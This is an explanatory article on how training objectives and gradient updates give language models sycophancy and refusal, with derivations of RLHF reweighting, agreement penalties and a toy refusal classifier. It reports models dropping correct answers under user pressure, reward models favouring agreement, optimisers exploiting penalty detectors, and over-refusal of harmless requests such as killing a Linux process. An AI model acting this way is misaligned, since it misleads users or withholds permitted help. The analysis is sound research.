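# How training objectives and gradient updates produce sycophancy and refusal, and what this explains about a model's internal computation

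## Training stages, objectives and the two behaviours

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. Developers train them further to turn them into assistants, and this training also produces habits that nobody wrote down as rules. Researchers have closely studied two of these habits, sycophancy and refusal. Sycophancy means agreeing with, deferring to or praising a user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Refusal means declining a request. Training shapes both through an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make the outputs that a training objective favours more probable.

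*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange with GPT-4. A user asks which country produced the most rice in 2020, and GPT-4 correctly answers China. The user doubts this and asks whether it is sure. GPT-4 apologises, cites data from the FAO (the United Nations food agency) and changes its answer to India.

The same year, a user asked Llama 2 Chat, an assistant model from Meta, how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). The model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert reproduces the reply in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, and adds that this kind of failure quickly became less common. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may not fail this way. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo 3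 7B was asked eight times how to kill a Python process and never refused. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one prompt and a different family of models, but it suggests that such refusals come from the later training.

Why a model is sycophantic or refuses requests is a different question from how its network produces those behaviours. Knowledge of the model's training can explain one well and the other poorly.

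### What one update does to one token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

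The training text supplies the token $y$ that actually came next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

$$L = -\log \pi_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss is zero if the model gave $y$ a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. A gradient step works out how $L$ would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. The effect is easiest to see at the logits, where differentiating the loss gives

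$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i - t_i$$

with $t_i = 1$ for the training token and $0$ for all the others. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call this quantity the prediction error: the predicted distribution minus the target. It is negative for the training token and positive for the rest. Since the step goes against the gradient, the logit of the training token rises and every other logit falls, by an amount proportional to the probability that the model had given that token.

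Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by giving "Sure" a probability of 0.7, "Sorry" 0.2 and "First" 0.1 as the first token, and the training response begins with "Sorry". The gradient is −0.8 on "Sorry", +0.7 on "Sure" and +0.1 on "First". A step of size one, taken directly on the logits, changes the probabilities to about 0.39 for "Sure", 0.50 for "Sorry" and 0.10 for "First". Almost all the probability that "Sorry" gains comes from "Sure". After many such steps, "Sorry" has nearly all the probability, and the error and the updates approach zero.

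The formula compares a distribution with a token and has no term for harm, honesty or users. Real updates change the weights, not the logits directly. All prompts share the same weights, so a step on one prompt can change the answers to others.

### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that most current models follow in some version. Pretraining applies the next-token loss to a very large body of text and produces the base model. Some developers add mid-training, which continues training on a smaller, better selection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. These responses can include explicit refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows the usual form of such data, in which a harmful prompt is paired with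 a stock apology followed by a reason.

Imitation needs somebody to write the good response, and it is often easier to compare two responses than to write one. Preference optimisation builds on such comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. Labellers see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r$, and that the difference between the scores fixes the odds of the choice:

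$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, by minimising

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

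where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. Only differences count. If every response to a prompt gained the same number of points, the loss would not move, so a single score has no meaning by itself. What the reward model picks up is whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, and that includes any fondness of the labellers for hearing that they are right.

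Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model against this reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and here the average runs over prompts $x$ and responses $y$ that this model itself generates. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart and is zero when they are identical, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there for good reasons: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without the penalty the output can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (Notation differs between papers here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026),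 in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the penalty by $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their paper means strong optimisation, the opposite of its meaning above.)

The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Optimisation thus reweights the probabilities that the reference model already gives to replies. If one reply scores one point more than another, optimisation multiplies its odds against the other by about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A reply that the reference model would never give still has zero probability, whatever its score. If replies that agree with the user tend to score higher, the reweighting can amplify agreement.

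Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues therefore define an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities and put it into the Bradley-Terry loss:

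$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The implicit reward is positive for a response that has become more probable than it was in the reference model and negative for one that has become less probable. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is one half at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and shrinks as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. Pushing down the rejected response also moves probability from unlikely outputs to those that were already likely, whether or not a labeller preferred them. *Learning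 Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this effect squeezing.

Many recipes now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families with published recipes, both go through such a stage after preference optimisation. Shapira and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward favours wrong answers only if someone specified the check badly, whereas a learned reward that favours agreement may accurately reflect what the labellers liked.

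### What the two words cover

Sycophancy is a loose term, and the looseness matters once people start arguing about where it comes from.

*Deference* means moving towards an answer because the prompt contains someone's claim that it is right. When Sharma and colleagues added a user's hesitant wrong guess to factual questions, accuracy dropped by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Tests of whether a model echoes a user's political or philosophical opinions also measure deference, although they have no correct answer to compare against.

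*Capitulation* means dropping a stated correct answer after the user objects in a later turn, as in the rice example. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges without any content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. This is evidence against the defence that people who object are sometimes right and a second look does no harm. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) also points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is badly placed to notice that the retraction is wrong.

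*Sycophantic praise* concerns judgments of quality. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested gave warmer feedback on the same argument or poem when the user claimed to like it, and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. In *social sycophancy*, which is broader, the model protects the user's self-image. Yang and colleagues measure it with ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores advice for emotional validation, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's premise. Part of the benchmark takes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and tests whether the model absolves posters the forum condemned.

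Training can reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. Yang and colleagues followed SmolLM3, a small open model, from its base version to its final one. Its score on a test of capitulation fell from 65.9% to 42.6%, while its score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.7%. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have concluded that training reduces sycophancy or that it increases it, depending on the test.

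Even for a single behaviour, the result can depend on how it is measured. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that in earlier studies chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports changed answers in 4–11% of cases after a neutral "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% after an explicit false claim. Results can also depend on whether a study counts only switches to another answer or includes cases where the model gives up answering. According to *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, mixing the two can reverse a comparison.

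Yao and colleagues measure deference more cleanly, using two quantities. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one before the suggestion is made, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can flip only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a user's remark reduces two models' leads by 1.5, a model that started with a lead of 1 may flip, but one that started with a lead of 4 will not. The remark influenced both equally, yet a count of changed answers makes the second model look unaffected. Some of the dispute over whether sycophancy comes from pretraining or from preference optimisation arises because such counts miss influence that doesn't flip the answer, and some arises because one side measured deference and the other measured capitulation.

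*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by reason. In a *safety refusal*, the model declines because the request appears harmful. In a *knowledge refusal*, it declines because it lacks the information, for example about events after its training data ends. The two can be worded almost identically. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched requests to separate them. For example, a request for someone's phone number calls for a knowledge refusal if the person does not exist and a safety refusal if the person is real and the number is private.

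*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Llama 2, now an old model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, full refusals fell to 14%. The weights were identical in both runs, so training alone does not determine how often a model refuses.

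### Training account and mechanism

To study what happens inside a network, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A direction is a vector in the space of these activations along which some property varies. Son and colleagues compute one for refusal at each layer $\ell$ by averaging a difference over matched pairs of prompts:

$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}_i\big[h_\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{refuse}}) - h_\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{answer}})\big]$$

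where $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the two prompts in pair $i$ are near-copies of which the model should refuse only one. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may make no use of it. Steering goes further: it adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and a change in behaviour is evidence that the direction matters for the output. Several groups have used these methods to find refusal directions in chat models.

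A training account explains a behaviour by the data, objective and updates that produced it, whereas a mechanism is the computation by which the trained network produces the behaviour. For example, Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions plus a small set of harmful prompts with refusals, and the resulting model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. On the training account, the updates made refusals more probable after dangerous requests, and this increase carried over to a harmless question that shares their vocabulary. The account implies that changing the responses in the data may lead the model to answer the balloon question.

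It leaves open what the network computes. The words "blow up" might trigger the apology wherever they occur, or the network might have some internal estimate of harm that the balloon question raises by mistake. Either computation would fit a dataset in which violent wording and violent intent nearly always occur together, so a low training loss doesn't show which one the network learned. Kim and Kim describe a prompt as the sum of its meaning and its surface wording, but they present this as a conceptual framework and don't claim that the network separates the two. Finding out which computation the network uses requires interventions on the activations and prompts in which only the wording or only the intent is violent. Even a researcher who finds a vector whose removal stops the apology has learned something about the mechanism but still doesn't know which training examples produced the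 vector.

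## Theory: when optimising a reward increases agreement

In the ideal case, RLHF reweights the reference model's responses by their reward, so whether the trained model agrees with users more than the reference model did depends on which responses gain probability. Shapira and colleagues derive the condition under which agreement increases on prompts where the user signals a false belief, either openly ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or through the framing of a question. They call a response agreeing if it endorses the belief and correcting otherwise. They measure a model's sycophancy as the average probability of an agreeing response over such prompts.

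### Reweighting as a covariance

From here on, $\beta$ follows their notation, so a large value means strong optimisation. The ideal policy, meaning the model's distribution over responses, becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}, \qquad Z_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Shapira and colleagues call $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base policy, although it is usually a model after SFT and not a base model.

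Let $g(x,y)$ be any number that records a behaviour, for instance 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z_\beta$. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z_\beta(x)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

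A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the reference model's responses, those showing the behaviour tend to have larger weights. The equation holds for any behaviour, so if $g$ marks refusals, it gives the condition under which optimisation increases refusal.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the result is simpler still. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing and its correcting responses. After optimisation the odds of agreeing are

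$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in the probability of agreeing is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\mathrm{agree}} - \bar r_{\mathrm{correct}}\big)$$

The bracketed term is the reward gap, the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy on a prompt rises if this gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

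Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1.0, every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.72$. If the reference model agrees with probability 0.30, its odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 1.16, which is a probability of about 0.54. The weak-optimisation formula gives 0.51, which is already slightly too low. If the reference model agrees with probability 0.02, the probability rises to only about 0.05.

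| Probability of agreeing before | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains the difference between the rows. A model that is already confident in its answer gives almost no agreeing responses for the optimiser to favour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates amplification, which is right for moderate $\beta$ but not in general, as the last column shows. Both models' log-odds move by the same amount, but the confident model starts further from the point where its answer flips, much like a model with a large lead in Yao and colleagues' terms.

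### Strong optimisation and the tails of the reward

When optimisation is strong, the mean gap and the change in agreement can have opposite signs, because exponential weighting strongly favours the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 and occasionally much more. Suppose one correction in ten scores 3, perhaps because it is unusually tactful. The mean gap is then 0.7 in favour of agreement. Starting from an even chance, a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises the probability of agreeing to 0.55, but a $\beta$ of 2 lowers it to 0.15, because the tactful corrections then have most of the probability. If the agreeing responses had the rare high scores instead, strong optimisation could raise agreement even though the mean gap favoured correction.

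A lemma in the paper's appendix explains these reversals. At any optimisation strength $\beta$, a behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the policy reached so far. Optimisation changes the mix of responses within each group, so the reward gap between groups at the end can differ from the gap measured at the start.

The same analysis covers best-of-N sampling, which uses a reward model without any training. The reference model writes $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. A given response wins if the other $N-1$ all score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and the change in behaviour is

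$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

The formula for best-of-N is exact unless rewards tie, whereas the formula for RLHF describes an ideal that real training only approaches. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the rewards. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, by any margin, the system corrects the user only when all $N$ drafts are corrections. A model that agrees 30% of the time then agrees 76% of the time at $N=4$, and one that agrees 2% of the time reaches 28% at $N=16$. RLHF also depends on the size of the differences, so two reward models with identical rankings can produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A best-of-N result is therefore evidence about what RLHF would do with the same reward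 model, but doesn't settle it.

### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation only amplifies a gap that is already in the reward, and a reward model gets its gaps from comparisons. Only mixed pairs, in which an annotator compares an agreeing response with a correcting one, say anything directly about agreement. Shapira and colleagues summarise them in a single number for each prompt, the mixed-pair bias:

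$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing response, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and $P$ is the share of annotators who would prefer $y_1$. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then $B(x)$ equals the reward gap. A mild preference for agreement is enough to matter. If 62% of annotators prefer the agreeing response in every mixed pair, the reward gap is about 0.5, the same gap that moved a model from 0.30 to 0.54 in the example above.

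Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward, because $B$ averages log-odds and a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing responses beat corrections 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth flatter the user so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement is more likely to win in 80% of mixed pairs, and it wins 56% of all comparisons. Yet the mean log-odds are $0.8 \times 0.85 - 0.2 \times 4.60 \approx -0.24$, so the reward model scores agreement lower on average.

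That negative gap does little to stop agreement from rising. In the same example, a $\beta$ of 2 raises the chance of agreeing from 30% to about 65%, because optimisation quickly eliminates the crude flattery and leaves the agreeing answers that annotators liked. Average agreement falls only when $\beta$ is below roughly 0.1.

Real preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. It requires log-odds to add up, so that the odds of A over B and of B over C fix the odds of A over C. Shapira and colleagues give a four-response example that violates this, in which $B$ is about 0.32 while the fitted reward has a gap of about −0.07. They also bound the damage. If the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs is $\varepsilon$, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

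$$\text{reward gap} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28. If the average error is five points, the same bias no longer guarantees a gap.

The bias is a preference for whatever the user believes, and it need not favour either side of a debate. It can be positive both for users who think a policy works and for users who think it fails, so a dataset that covers both groups evenly can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

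Sharma and colleagues found signs that human annotators have this bias, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might. An annotator may like the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer the agreeing answer because it looks true. The second effect should be strongest when people label responses to their own prompts, because they share any misconceptions the prompts contain. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic rewards and models than labelling by independent annotators, but they did not test this. In principle, it could be tested fairly simply by having prompt writers and independent annotators label the same pairs and comparing their mixed-pair bias.

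### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a hesitant wrong guess by the user or, after the model's first answer, an objection ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses with a system prompt that told the model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting responses with one that put accuracy first. In one example, the user suspects that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The agreeing response says this is basically right, and the correcting response explains that it can't happen. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

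The gap was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, slightly more often after an objection than after a guess, and the rate was similar for all three reward models. So on most prompts these reward models scored the correction higher. This percentage doesn't reflect how large each gap is or how evenly the policy is split between agreeing and correcting, and predicting the overall change from the theory requires both.

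The measurement is best treated as approximate. The two system prompts probably changed more than agreement. Replies written to support someone may be warmer or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The theory also defines the gap over responses that the reference model gives without these instructions, which the instructed responses only imitate. In at least one of the prompts shown, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly a failure.

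They then tested whether agreement changed in the predicted direction. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model (a Llama 3 model after SFT) answer them, and applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Part of this result follows almost automatically, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the theory did not guarantee that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses would also predict the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses, as it did here.

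A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version across the full set of prompts. This fits the account but is a weaker test of it, because it compares only one pair of checkpoints and doesn't show that the increase came from prompts with a positive gap.

Earlier experiments in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) support the view that whether optimisation increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the particular reward. The experiments measured sycophantic praise: how much more often a model's feedback on a poem became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. Under best-of-N, this difference grew with $N$ when the reward model was UltraRM and shrank when it was Starling-RM, which was fitted only to synthetic preferences. Yet Starling-LM,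 a language model trained against Starling-RM by its developers using reinforcement learning, was slightly more sycophantic than its starting model, so best-of-N and RLHF can evidently change sycophancy in opposite directions even with the same reward model.

### Penalising agreement

If a positive gap causes the increase, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing responses should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest such change. Among all policies that agree with the user's false belief no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. There is exactly one, and it is the policy that RLHF would produce with the reward

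$$r(x,y) - \lambda^*(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one. The penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief. It cancels the factor $m_1/m_0$ by which optimisation would have multiplied the odds of agreeing, and it vanishes if optimisation would have reduced agreement anyway.

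In the first worked example, the required penalty $\lambda^*$ is 0.5, equal to the reward gap, and the model stays at 0.30. When rewards vary within a group, $\lambda^*$ can differ from the mean reward gap. For the annotators who recoil from crude flattery, the mean gap is −0.24, so a developer who looked only at the mean would apply no penalty, but at $\beta = 2$ the required penalty is about 0.74.

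The penalty is also "minimal" in that it removes only the increase in agreement. If the reference model endorses a misconception 30% of the time, the trained model still will too. Because a separate coefficient for every prompt is impractical, Shapira and colleagues propose a single shared $\lambda$ that holds agreement constant on average, so agreement may still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

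They did not train a model with this penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman as empirical support for a shared penalty, though that method differs in several ways. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe on about 400 labelled examples to read a sycophancy score from the reward model's activations, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They chose the multiple to make the scaled score's spread three quarters of the reward's, rather than deriving it from a condition on amplification. With the corrected UltraRM reward, best-of-N reduced sycophantic praise as $N$ grew to 32, so a penalty can reverse the direction of selection. It remains untested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

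Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) have since added an agreement penalty to reinforcement learning in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. One of their reward's five terms penalises hedging and endorsing the user's opinion. Others reward staying close to the answer the model gave without pressure from the user. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, but the size of the drop varied. On factual questions, a score for how far answers drift under pressure fell from 0.049 to 0.032 in Mistral-7B, but only from 0.016 to 0.015 in Qwen3. The penalty applies even where the evidence supports the user, so the other terms have to offset it. The result is therefore little evidence of what an agreement penalty does alone.

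Any such penalty needs a detector of agreement, and optimisation will exploit the detector's mistakes. In the Stanford course report *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions where the user believes the wrong answer. The reward was for correctness, minus a deference score from another language model. The deference score fell by 4 to 7 points out of 100 in two runs, compared with 3 points when the reward was for correctness alone. But a separate measure, computed from activations, rose slightly. When Carneiro penalised that measure as well, it fell sharply, but the fall in the deference score was no longer statistically significant. These are small effects in one setup.

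A linear probe may also be too simple a detector. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including some of the strongest open ones, and found that all the biases they looked for persist, including sycophancy. They could reduce biases towards length, position and confident wording by removing a direction from the reward model's final activations, but this did not work for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a trained score instead of deleting a direction, and they worked with older reward models, so the newer finding does not directly contradict theirs. It is still a reason not to assume that their result carries over.

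A penalty that reduces agreement can still leave the optimiser other ways to exploit the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, a penalty on long responses shortened them as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. A penalty on agreement could have a similar side effect. The minimal penalty leaves the relative probabilities among correcting responses as RLHF set them, so if the reward favours overconfident corrections, the model will produce more of those when the penalty shifts probability from agreement to correction. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference-based training, and none had reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

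Another approach is to replace the reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that combines an answer with a prediction of what others will answer. It proves that, with a large enough group of responses, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, so the mean gap favours honesty. As the tail examples show, this ensures that weak optimisation reduces sycophancy, but strong optimisation could still increase it.

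### What the covariance result covers

The theorem assumes that the optimiser can choose any distribution over responses for each prompt separately. Under that assumption, it predicts how often a model will agree after training. It explains the change in that rate but not the starting rate, so the 30% in the example must come from earlier stages such as pretraining or SFT. The theorem also assumes that optimisation reaches its ideal end point, whereas real runs stop early and use reward models fitted to a finite number of comparisons.

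The equations contain no weights or activations, so they do not specify the mechanism. One network might recall the correct answer and then override it when the user objects, while in another the user's claim might interfere with recalling the answer. The theorem describes both equally well if they give the same responses with the same probabilities.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately. Raising the reward for agreeing answers to nutrition questions changes the ideal policy only on those questions. In a real network, the same training could also affect answers to history questions or to users who state no opinion, because the weights are shared. The theorem therefore doesn't cover sycophancy that spreads from neutral-looking training pairs.

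## Theory: how an update on one prompt changes answers to others

A small gradient step on one prompt changes the answer to another by an amount that depends on how similar the two prompts' gradients are. This offers a simple explanation of over-refusal and helps explain how preference optimisation can raise the probability of responses that no labeller chose.

### One step, two prompts

Let $z(x)$ be the logits that a network with weights $\theta$ computes for the token after prompt $x$. A step of size $\eta$ on the next-token loss changes the weights by

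$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top\big(\pi(x)-t\big)$$

where $\pi(x)-t$ is the prediction error, the predicted probabilities minus the target. The new weights shift the logits on another prompt $x'$ by about $\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\Delta\theta$, which gives

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,\big(\pi(x)-t\big), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column for each vocabulary token. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, one of a logit on $x'$ and one of a logit on $x$. If the entry for "Sorry" on both prompts is large and positive, raising the logit of "Sorry" after one prompt also tends to raise it after the other. If every entry is zero, the step leaves the logits on $x'$ unchanged.

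*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) bases its analysis of fine-tuning on this decomposition and illustrates it with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. It barely changes the network's predictions for images that look very different.

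The formula ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, so it is accurate only for small steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which changes which prompts affect each other. $K$ also depends on the current weights, so adding up the effects of thousands of steps is simple only if $K$ stays roughly constant, as it does in very wide networks trained with very small steps. Ren and Sutherland think that assuming a constant $K$ may be too strong for fine-tuning language models, but that assuming $K$ changes slowly is reasonable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It argues that fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights is approximately a regression on the gradients of the starting model.

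### A toy refusal classifier

Consider a classifier with two features, which record whether a prompt contains the words "kill" and "person". Its refusal logit is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, and a positive logit means refusal. Both weights start at zero, so every prompt initially has a refusal probability of 0.5.

We now train it once on "how to kill a person", with refusal as the target and a step size of 0.5. The prediction error is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so each of the two weights rises by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

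| Prompt | Features shared with the trained prompt | Refusal logit | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a person | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| How to kill a Python process | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| How to bake bread | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Here the kernel is the number of shared features, and each logit changes by 0.25 times that number. The classifier has become more likely to refuse the Python question, although no training example mentioned Python, and this over-refusal comes from a shared feature.

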